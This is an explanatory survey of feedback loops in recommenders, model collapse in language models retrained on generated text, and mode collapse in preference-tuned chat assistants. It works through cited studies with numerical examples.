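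The study measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly across items and approaches 1 if a few items account for nearly all of them. As the adoption rate rose from zero to 100 per cent, individual shoppers' purchases became more evenly spread on average, with their mean coefficient falling by 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the recommender. But total demand became more concentrated under most of the recommenders, and its coefficient rose by up to 28 per cent.

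These results are compatible because shoppers can all add the same products to what they buy. If ten people who each buy a different product all start buying coffee as well, every basket becomes more varied, but coffee now accounts for a large share of all purchases.

The average similarity between shoppers, measured by the Jaccard index, rose by as much as 110 per cent under LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular categories, but fell by up to 33 per cent under NeuMF. NeuMF was also the most accurate recommender in the test before the simulation began, so accurate prediction did not depend on making shoppers alike.

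A 2026 study by Barlacchi and colleagues revises the finding about individual variety. It used eight recommenders and followed shoppers over time as well as comparing results across adoption rates at the end. Higher adoption still usually went with more varied individual purchases, but at any given adoption rate each person's purchases became less varied month by month. Adoption mainly affected how varied purchases were when the decline began.

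The decline was so similar at all adoption rates that some of it probably comes from the rule for independent choices, which favours popular items and those the shopper has bought before. Adoption did affect demand, though. Under one recommender, coffee sold 36 per cent more when shoppers followed 80 per cent of recommendations than when they followed 20 per cent.

In the 2026 study, the size of the effect also depended on the catalogue. On Amazon data, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the similarity between shoppers as adoption rose from zero to 100 per cent. On Last.fm, where 366 listeners chose among 9,254 artists, the largest increase was about 15 per cent.

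In both studies, real data supply the starting point and the timing and size of purchases, while a rule generates the choices. The simulated shoppers also lack the fixed tastes that Chaney and colleagues assume. What shoppers bought before, including recommended items, influences what they later choose on their own, so the simulations cannot fully separate changes in habit from changes in what the service shows.

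### Weighting choices by the chance of seeing an item

To help separate users' tastes from the recommender's influence, Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to at least record information about the recommender in use along with users' behaviour. Recording the propensity, the probability that the service would show a given item to a given user, is particularly useful.

Inverse propensity weighting uses this probability to correct the data. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) is an early application of the method to recommenders. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) gives the corrected loss, which in simplified notation is

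Corrected loss = (1/N) × the sum of error(u, i) / p(u, i)

N is the number of possible pairs of a user u and an item i. The sum covers only the pairs for which the service has a reaction, and p(u, i) is the probability that it has one for a given pair. A reaction that had a one-in-five chance of being in the data counts five times, to make up for similar ones that are missing. If the probabilities are right, the result is on average the loss the service would have measured if every user had tried every item.

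Suppose that a service wants to know how many of its 100 users would click on a folk song. Half of them are folk fans, who click 80 per cent of the time, and the others click 20 per cent of the time, so the true average is 50 per cent. The service shows the song to 40 of the fans, and 32 click. It shows it to 10 of the others, and 2 click. The raw click rate is 34 out of 50, or 68 per cent, which is too high because the fans were more likely to see the song. Dividing each group's clicks by its chance of seeing the song corrects this:

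(32/0.8 + 2/0.2) / 100 = 0.50

The correction is accurate only if the propensities are. If the service had wrongly recorded 0.4 for the second group, the estimate would have been 45 per cent. Small propensities also make the result unstable. If only one of the 50 people in the second group had seen the song, the group's estimated click rate would have been either zero or 100 per cent, depending on that person's reaction. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) lists both the need for accurate propensities and the high variance as drawbacks. Weighting also cannot help with an item that has no chance of appearing, because there are no reactions to weight.

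In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users less alike while giving them more value. Krauth and colleagues adapted the method to services that retrain repeatedly and may not show the same item to a user twice. Their version uses the probability of each recommendation given the system's latest estimates of users' tastes. When an item cannot appear again, the method relies on reactions from earlier steps. Its basic form therefore assumes that people would react to an item the same way at any time, so it depends on fixed tastes, as the simulations do.

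On a benchmark derived from Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the method reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82. Giving popular items less weight reduced it only to 1.99. The method's effect on similarity depended on whether feedback had made recommendations more alike. It reduced similarity in the MovieLens simulation, where feedback had done so, and increased it in the version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation where feedback had not. The method is designed to estimate tastes accurately and has no term for diversity.

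### Changing what the service shows

A service can weaken the loop by choosing some of its recommendations at random. Past behaviour has no influence on these, so reactions to them are much better evidence of taste. However, users see worse recommendations. If the usual recommendations bring a click 10 per cent of the time and random ones 1 per cent, replacing one recommendation in twenty loses about 4.5 per cent of clicks. Even a small amount of data from random recommendations can be valuable, and *Causal Inference for Recommendation* describes work that used it to estimate the propensities for the rest of the data. A learner can also find out from them how much it influences people, which is a drawback if training rewards it for using that influence.

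The music market offers some evidence from real people that order matters. Inequality was lower when songs appeared in random order than when the most downloaded came first, although participants in both experiments could see the download counts. The layout also changed from a grid to a column, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

Popularity-aware re-ranking leaves the prediction model alone and changes the order of its list, for example by using

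Final score = predicted interest − λ × popularity

Suppose a hit has a predicted interest of 0.60 and a popularity of 0.9, while an obscure song has 0.55 and 0.1. If λ is 0.1, subtracting λ times popularity gives final scores of 0.51 and 0.54, so the obscure song moves ahead. If the predictions are right, the chance of a click on the top song falls from 60% to 55%. Re-ranking can reduce the skew toward popular songs whether that skew comes from sparse data, compression or a feedback loop.

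A single penalty for everyone is a poor fit for users who really prefer hits. The service could instead adapt the measure that Schirmer and colleagues use and set each person a separate target based on their earlier choices. But if earlier recommendations steered those choices towards hits, the target will include the same confounding that the service is trying to remove.

Shashidhar and colleagues instead propose making the recommender's error rate similar for mainstream and niche users, and report that this reduces popularity bias in their experiments. A recommender that already has the lowest possible average error will lose some accuracy at first under this condition, but it will keep niche users who may otherwise leave, along with the data they provide.

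Services may underrate all these remedies if they test them on old data. Chaney and colleagues note that behaviour shaped by one recommender will favour similar recommenders in later tests, so a corrected system can score worse even if it would serve people better. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) therefore reviews remedies that researchers have tested with continuing model updates. It notes that many methods in an earlier survey of popularity bias had only offline tests, which cannot show how people's reactions to a corrected list would affect the next model.

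## Language models retrained on generated text

A recommender that retrains on its users' choices learns from people, even if it has influenced them, whereas a language model can learn from text that another model wrote, with no person in between. The model being trained has to predict the next word in that text, so the earlier model supplies its targets.

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and then of variety, over generations of models trained on generated text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) attribute it to three kinds of error that build up from one generation to the next. A finite sample misses some content, a model may be too simple for its data, and training may not find the best fit. Finite sampling alone can cause collapse.

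### What finite samples lose

Suppose the original data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone draws 100 numbers from it and fits a new bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The next generation fits a curve to 100 numbers from that curve, and so on. A sample always lies a little closer to its own average than to the true mean, so each fit keeps on average 99 per cent of the variance. After 100 generations, the average is

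0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the shortfall and keeps the average variance across runs at 1, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Random changes multiply, so a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink.

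*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of generations until collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million numbers per generation, the maximum-likelihood fit would still have 99.99 per cent of the original variance after 100 generations.

Rare items are more likely to be lost. If an item has a probability of 0.001, the chance that it is missing from 1,000 samples is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives it a probability of zero, so it cannot appear in any later sample. If it does appear, it faces a similar risk in the next generation. Under a formula from Suresh and colleagues, a word that occurs once in a large body of text has about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten generations when each generation replaces the text with one of the same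 size. A word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive ten generations and has about an 86 per cent chance of surviving 100. Neural networks rarely give a word a probability of exactly zero, so in practice rare content tends to become gradually less likely instead of vanishing in one step.

This process resembles the Pólya urn, in which two equally good songs competed for clicks. In the urn, every past click keeps its weight, so the songs' shares settle. In retraining, each generation discards the previous data, so the shares keep drifting until only one item is left.

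### Lower loss without a reward for it

The bell curve also shows how generated data can become easier to predict. Suppose each model predicts the average of its data and its loss is the squared error. Over 100 generations, the expected loss on the current data falls from 1 to 0.37. The average also drifts, by an expected squared distance of 0.63, so the expected loss on the original data rises from 1 to 1.63.

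If many laboratories ran this process separately, each one's outputs would become more uniform but less like the other laboratories' outputs. The total variance across all of them would stay at 1 on average, with 0.37 within each laboratory and 0.63 between them. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, find that exchanging generated data reduces the differences between models, and prove a limit on how different the models in such a network can remain.

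Each model in the chain is an influence-blind learner. It fits data from before its own outputs, and its training doesn't reward it for making its successor's data narrower and easier to predict. Even if one treats the whole chain as a single learner with an incentive to narrow its data, ordinary retraining doesn't reveal that incentive. A developer could reveal it by repeatedly keeping the models whose successors had the lowest loss on generated text.

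A falling loss is therefore not evidence of an incentive, or even good evidence of a better model. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a project that trained models entirely on generated text. Fits to the project's training runs suggest that the loss can fall lower on this text than on two collections of ordinary documents. The paper warns that losses on different texts are not directly comparable, so it compares the models on separate tasks.

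### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested collapse with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process. They ran each experiment five times.

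A perplexity of 20 means that a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 20. When generations after the first trained on no original data, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Even a perplexity of 28 was far better than the 115 of the model before any fine-tuning, so the later models had still learned much of the task from generated text.

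Later models produced more passages that were likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition alone did not explain the decline, because penalizing repeated phrases roughly doubled perplexity.

The experiment doesn't isolate finite sampling, however. The models generated text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one. This favours common phrases even when there is plenty of data. The experiment also replaced all of the original data, a choice other researchers soon disputed.

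### Replacing data or adding to them

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that generated text on the internet accumulates alongside older text rather than replacing it. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of stories as large as the original set. In one version of the experiment, the next model trained only on the new set. In another, it trained on the original stories and all the sets generated so far.

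They also varied the sampling temperature. At 1.0 the model samples words with the probabilities it has learned, and at lower values it chooses likely words more often. The table gives the loss on test stories for a 9-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

| Training data | Loss at temperature 1.0 | Loss at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories, generation 1 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Accumulated stories, generation 4 | 1.74 | 1.75 |
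| Replaced stories, generation 4 | 2.39 | 5.82 |
| Replaced stories, generation 10 | 2.91 | 9.85 |

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried replacing the stories with purely generated sets as large as the accumulated ones. At temperature 1.0, the loss in generation 4 was 2.18, better than with ordinary replacement but still worse than at the start. Keeping the original stories therefore helped in a way that the amount of data doesn't explain.

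A calculation for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to noisy data, helps to explain why. Let c be the expected error of the first fit. With replacement, every generation adds another error of the same size, so the error after n generations is nc. With accumulation, the i-th set is only 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much and contributes 1/i² as much squared error:

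c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65c

After 100 generations, the error is 100c with replacement and about 1.63c with accumulation. If the training sets are purely generated but grow as fast as the accumulated data, the error is about 5.2c and keeps rising slowly. Accumulation also changes the outcome for the bell curve. With 100 samples per generation, the curve then keeps about 98 per cent of its variance on average, however long the process runs, according to a formula in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026).

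The two sides of the dispute partly mean different things by collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean error that grows without limit, which accumulating data can prevent even while variety declines. Their image models, trained on photographs of faces, generated fewer details such as glasses even when the data accumulated. Earlier OpenAI models wrote the "original" stories in their text experiment, so that experiment shows the value of keeping the starting data, whoever wrote them. In *Context Collapse* (2025), Ott proves for simple models that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or remain in use.

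### The question in 2025 and 2026

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) directly compared different shares of generated text in chains of seven retrained generations of GPT-2. The share in each training set ranged from none to all, and fresh real text made up the rest. Performance on real text nearly levelled off when the data were mixed, but kept getting worse when all the data were generated. One chain used only real data and the same amount of training, which helps to separate the effect of generated text from that of repeated fine-tuning.

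Much larger studies have trained models on generated text for a single round. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with web pages that a model had rephrased and with textbooks that a model had written from short outlines.

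When data was plentiful, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages brought no such gain, but it did no harm either. Training only on generated textbooks led to notably higher loss. Mixing in web pages helped, but a mixture that was two-thirds textbooks still did worse than web pages alone. Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse mixed. A single round of training can show what generated text lacks, but not whether more is lost with each generation.

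Developers now use generated text on a large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one model whose training data included more than 8 trillion generated tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them from rephrased web pages. Unlike the chains in the collapse experiments, rephrasing starts every passage from an existing document, so the new version can retain rare facts. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found that carefully rephrasing a small collection of human text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating it, without the distribution collapsing.

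The project in *It's All Training* generated its whole training set, almost 80 billion tokens, mainly from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this set scored 11 to 17 points higher than otherwise identical models trained on ordinary documents, even after those models had received extra training in answering questions. When the developers asked one large model to write questions, it used a narrow range of phrasings, even when they rotated the instructions. So they trained a separate model to write questions and randomly varied features such as the type of question, its difficulty and the kind of user asking it.

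These results are strong evidence against the idea that generated text always damages a model, but they do not refute the theory of collapse, which concerns many generations with little or no outside data. The large projects use documents from outside the loop and control what the generator writes. Nobody has shown what would happen if developers repeated such a process many times at this scale, with each new model writing the data for the next.

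### Faithful samples and likeliest answers

The much faster collapse at temperature 0.3 has a cause other than chance. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates it with photographs of women who work in health care. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the likeliest label calls all of them nurses. If its labels make up half of the training data, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 per cent. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probability calls two-thirds of the women nurses, so the share stays at 67 per cent.

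Always answering "nurse" is right 67 per cent of the time, whereas random labels in the correct proportions are right only 56 per cent of the time. A score for accuracy therefore rewards the most likely answer for each picture. It doesn't reward the effect of that answer on later data, which become easier to predict as "nurse" becomes more common.

A low temperature has a similar effect. At 0.3, a model that has learned the proportions 67 and 33 per cent writes "nurse" 91 per cent of the time. If the next model learns from those labels and samples at the same temperature, the share exceeds 99.9 per cent. Larger samples would not prevent this, because the shift is systematic. Faithful sampling removes the shift, but rare items can still disappear by chance if the samples are small.

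Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on the bias that can build up if people keep contributing data. In each round, people label m new examples and the model labels k. Suppose that the model's bias is never more than δ greater than that of its training data. Its total added bias is then at most

δ(m + k)/m

The limit is 5δ if the model labels 80 per cent of new examples and 2δ if it labels half. Fresh human data reduce the effect, but a model that greatly exaggerates patterns in its training data can still become very biased. In an image-labelling experiment, people were labelled female in 70 per cent of the original pictures from a set of activities, and the first model gave that label in 90 per cent. After 16 rounds the figure was 95 per cent or more, even when humans labelled half of the new pictures.

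A test with language models compared beam search with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more likely words and leaves out the least likely. In this setting, more quotation marks in a passage indicated more repetitive text. Human passages averaged 0.1 quotation marks. Over 13 rounds in which models wrote 80 per cent of the new data, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Both methods used the same kind of model and training objective, so a difference in training incentives cannot explain the gap.

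### When someone chooses which outputs to keep

People rarely publish everything that a model generates. For example, the image generator Midjourney gives users four pictures per request, and they may pick one to enlarge. A public dataset collects the enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study what happens when new models train on outputs that people have chosen in this way.

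In their model, a person sees K outputs and picks output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is how much the person likes it. If K is very large, one round of choosing and retraining changes the probability of x from pₜ(x) to

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^r(x) / (the average of e^r under pₜ)

Suppose a model draws cats and dogs equally often, people are twice as likely to pick a given cat picture as a given dog picture, and each new model is trained on the pictures they pick. The share of cats rises to 67 per cent after one round, 97 per cent after five and 99.9 per cent after ten. Each model only imitates the pictures people picked, but the loop shifts the output towards what people prefer. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds have the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to tune chat assistants to people's ratings, with a penalty for departing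 from the original model whose strength, 1/t, falls with every round.

This process optimizes for what people like, which isn't necessarily predictability. If people choose cats because they like cats, the pictures become easier to predict as a side effect. If people like a thousand different pictures equally, and more than any others, then with unlimited samples, at least, the loop keeps all thousand in their original proportions and doesn't favor the more predictable ones.

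A chooser that kept outputs because they were easy to predict would be different. Ferbach and colleagues tested a similar rule, which favoured images that a classifier could label confidently, and found that the loop could amplify bias. A clearer case would be a developer who scores a language model on the text that passes a filter and adjusts the filter to improve that score. The filter would then have a predictability incentive, even though every language model in the loop would still only imitate its data.

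*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* uses reinforcement learning to reward the generator partly for its text's influence on the model that trains on it. The generator could gain by writing simple, repetitive passages if developers measured this influence by the new model's loss on the generated text, but not if they used its loss on a fixed set of human text. The project also updates its generators to target material that the model has not yet learned, which works against a preference for easy text.

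### Real data, verification and data origin

Real data can bring back content that generated text has lost. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls keeping human data in the training mix the standard protection against collapse. When people also choose which outputs to keep, the result depends on how much real data each round includes. Suppose that half of each round's training data are real pictures, with equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the other half are generated pictures chosen by people who prefer cats. The share of cats then settles at about 64 per cent instead of approaching 100, because the real data limit the shift without removing the preference that causes it.

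Real data offers less protection against deliberate manipulation. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an attacker interfered with the choice of images, and adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent the harm.

Verification checks generated data before a model trains on it, for example by running a program or comparing an answer with a trusted source. This can remove errors that retraining would otherwise pass on. But verification also determines which data remains, so a biased verifier can narrow the data. Qiao and colleagues consider a hospital that accepts only generated patient records resembling those of its own patients. Unusual cases from elsewhere fail the check, even if they are realistic.

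They prove that such selection can shrink the variance to zero even when the original data stay in the training set. Random errors in different generations partly cancel out, but a biased filter pushes every generation in the same direction. Meanwhile, the original data become a shrinking share of the total. One remedy they test is a shared standard of comparison that several institutions build without exchanging their raw records.

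Developers can control the share of real data only if they know which data are real. Shumailov and colleagues propose that companies share information about where text came from. They warn that otherwise, later developers may be at a disadvantage compared with those who collected web data before generated text became common. Developers can also watermark a model's output with a hidden pattern that software can detect. Taori and Hashimoto note that Google researchers began to watermark machine translations because they worried that their system would train on its own output.

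*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists watermarks among the ways to find and remove generated data. Text without a watermark is harder to sort. *SynthSentry* (2026), which tries to detect generated text in training data, reports mixed results from tests too small to be conclusive. Removing text because a model generated it can also discard useful material, such as the rephrased pages that sped up training in Kang and colleagues' study. If developers recorded each page's source document and the model that rewrote it, they could keep such pages while limiting how often they go through the loop of generation and retraining.

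## Chat assistants that give nearly the same answer every time

Model collapse builds up over generations of retraining, but mode collapse can appear within a single model when developers tune it into a chat assistant. If someone asks such an assistant for a joke about coffee five times, it may tell the same one each time, although it has learned many others. The models in the model collapse experiments only imitated their data, whereas an assistant's training may also reward some answers over others.

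### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They put 100 of these to 25 models and sampled 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The resulting similarity score is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

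When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from two different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. A sampling method designed to increase variety helped only a little, as 61 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8.

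These scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Random pairs of answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when they express different ideas, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) note in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Using the original answers of 43 models, they found that pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than a comparison with unrelated texts suggests. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a reference for scale only.

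The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described the answers as two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and found a river in 80.5 per cent of them. Some answers contained several metaphors. Sculptors and pickpockets were both more common than weavers, and many rarer images appeared, such as glaciers and candles. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics the team tried.

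The river has been a common metaphor for time since antiquity, but nobody knows how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people for answers to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### From a base model to an assistant

A base model only predicts the next word of existing text. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in two stages. In supervised tuning, the model trains on example requests with good answers, again by predicting each next word. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to score answers in line with their choices. Under the usual assumption, a score gap of 1 means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time. The assistant is then trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly.

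The second stage has common variations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is meant to achieve the same result, but it fits the assistant to the comparisons without a separate reward model. When software can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers often use a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

An assistant trained on rewards alone might drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often add a penalty for leaving a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. Write π(y) for the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, π₀(y) for its probability under the reference model, and r(y) for its reward. Training maximizes

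average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where both averages are over the tuned model's own answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible tuned policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to ask whether a perfectly trained assistant would give varied answers, and find that under common settings it would not.

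Suppose the reference model tells joke A 60 per cent of the time and joke B 40 per cent, A's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.2. Tuning multiplies the odds of A by e^(1/0.2), or about 148, raising them from 1.5 to about 223. The tuned model therefore tells A 99.6 per cent of the time, although raters would prefer B in more than a quarter of comparisons. Repeated selection of generated pictures sharpens the distribution in the same way, and a β of 0.2 is equivalent to five rounds of selection.

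The penalties used in practice are often weaker. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β, the penalty's weight. If 80 per cent of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference model gives both equally often, a β of 0.1 makes the tuned model choose the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time.

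If A and B have the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the split stays at 60/40. In this formula, differences in reward cause the collapse among good answers, and a small difference is enough if β is small.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good answers do not get equal rewards, because raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to trust text that is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues use the log probability of an answer under the base model to measure how typical it is, and write the reward as

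r(y) = quality(y) + α log π₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the tuned policy gives a probability proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(y)/β)

Suppose the two jokes are equally good, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The exponent on π₀ is then 6, so the odds in favour of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, and the 60/40 split becomes about 92/8. The bias that causes this shift makes A's reward only 0.2 higher than B's, so raters would choose A about 55 per cent of the time.

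Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which raters had scored both correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another.

This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence about how much collapse that preference causes. Zhang and colleagues measured log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so the estimates of α do not carry over directly to long answers. Answers matched on correctness can also still differ in other qualities. If clear writing is both more probable and more helpful, part of the estimated bias is a reasonable judgement of quality.

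Sharpening can also make different assistants alike, but only if they start out favouring the same answer. Two models that both split 60/40 between two jokes tell the same joke 52 per cent of the time, and after sharpening to 92/8 they do so 85 per cent of the time. If the second model instead starts at 45/55, the same sharpening takes it to 23/77, and agreement between the two falls from 49 to 27 per cent even though each has become more repetitive. Jiang and colleagues suggest that real assistants may resemble one another because they share training data or were trained on other models' output, but they did not test either explanation.

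### Raters, objectives and training data

GX-Chen and colleagues think the training objective itself limits variety, even when ratings are free of typicality bias. When rewards differ even slightly, a weak penalty for departing from the reference model concentrates nearly all the probability on the best answer. When rewards are equal, the tuned model keeps the reference model's proportions, so a good answer that was rare stays rare.

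In one experiment, they trained a language model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already wrote more often. The experiment used no raters, so typicality bias could not have caused the collapse. The formula does not fully explain it either. With equal rewards, the formula preserves the original proportions, so it never makes the rarer answer the more common one, as must have happened in the runs that settled on 2.

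Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. A model that learns from its own samples gets more practice with the answers it already gives often. Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i, and let aᵢ be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. In a simplified model of training without a penalty,

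rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose a chat assistant gives correct answer A 50 per cent of the time, correct answer B 30 per cent, and wrong answers the rest. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, so A gains on B although the two are equally good. In this model the effect weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct answer approaches zero. A penalty also counteracts the effect. With few samples per step, chance can increase the imbalance further, much as early clicks did for the two equally good songs.

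Some assistants lose most of their variety before any training on rewards. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released versions from each stage of tuning. They sampled 16 answers to each request in 15 kinds of task and measured diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

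| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the tuned Think model and then trained on answers from a wider range of sources. This restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity, but DPO then reduced diversity again. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which diversity disappears varies with the training data. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the data, because the two versions also had different starting points.

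Supervised tuning uses no rewards, so neither typicality bias nor the tuned-policy formula can directly explain the Think version's large loss of diversity. The two models that wrote its training examples may have lost diversity in their own tuning, however. The reinforcement learning results also suggest that the formula describes what training moves toward better than it describes the finished model. Think and Instruct had no penalty at this stage. In theory, that should leave only the highest-scoring answers, but Think's diversity rose slightly.

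Wrong answers add to diversity, so losing some of it can be harmless. Among answers that followed instructions correctly, 83 per cent of the fall in diversity remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On one set of programming tasks, only 38 per cent remained, and the rest of the fall came from eliminating errors. In creative writing, where there are no wrong answers to remove, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Even so, a language model judging the stories chose the tuned models' versions more than 97 per cent of the time.

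### When tuning leaves a model too diverse

Supervised tuning does not always narrow a model too far. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with the people or data they are meant to imitate, using the collision probability. This is the chance that two independent answers to the same request are the same or, in a more general version, how similar they are on average. The collision ratio is the model's figure divided by the target population's. A model repeats itself too much if the ratio is above 1 and varies too much if it is below 1.

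If people split 60/40 between two answers, their collision probability is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. A model that splits 92/8 has a collision probability of about 0.85, and the ratio of its collision probability to theirs is 1.64. If people split 90/10, their collision probability is 0.82. A model that has trained on too little data might learn only part of this preference and split 80/20. Its collision probability is then 0.68 and the ratio is 0.83, so its answers are still more varied than people's.

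Skobelev and colleagues prove that the average ratio over many training runs can fall on either side of 1. Random variation between runs always raises it. Systematic error in what the model has learned can raise or lower it, depending on whether the model gives too much or too little probability to common answers. When they trained small models on artificial languages with known probabilities, they found errors in both directions.

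Existing assistants also differ in how varied their answers are. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied solutions than human programmers did.

### Optimization without a predictability incentive

Preference tuning differs from the mechanical loops in music markets and retrained models because the assistant's score can rise when it concentrates on a few answers. This is still not an incentive to make targets predictable, because the assistant's reward depends on the answer it writes and it is not forecasting anything.

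The answers do become easier to predict. In the typicality bias example, the uncertainty about which joke the assistant will tell, p(1 − p), falls from 0.24 to about 0.07. This would help someone betting on the next joke, but the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone predicts it correctly.

Typicality bias comes closest to being an exception, because it rewards text that has a high probability under the base model. But the base model stays fixed, and the assistant isn't rewarded when someone forecasts its answers correctly. If raters slightly preferred unusual text instead, the same training would make the answers harder to predict. With α at −0.05 and β still at 0.1, the exponent on π₀ would be 0.5, and the 60/40 split would become 55/45.

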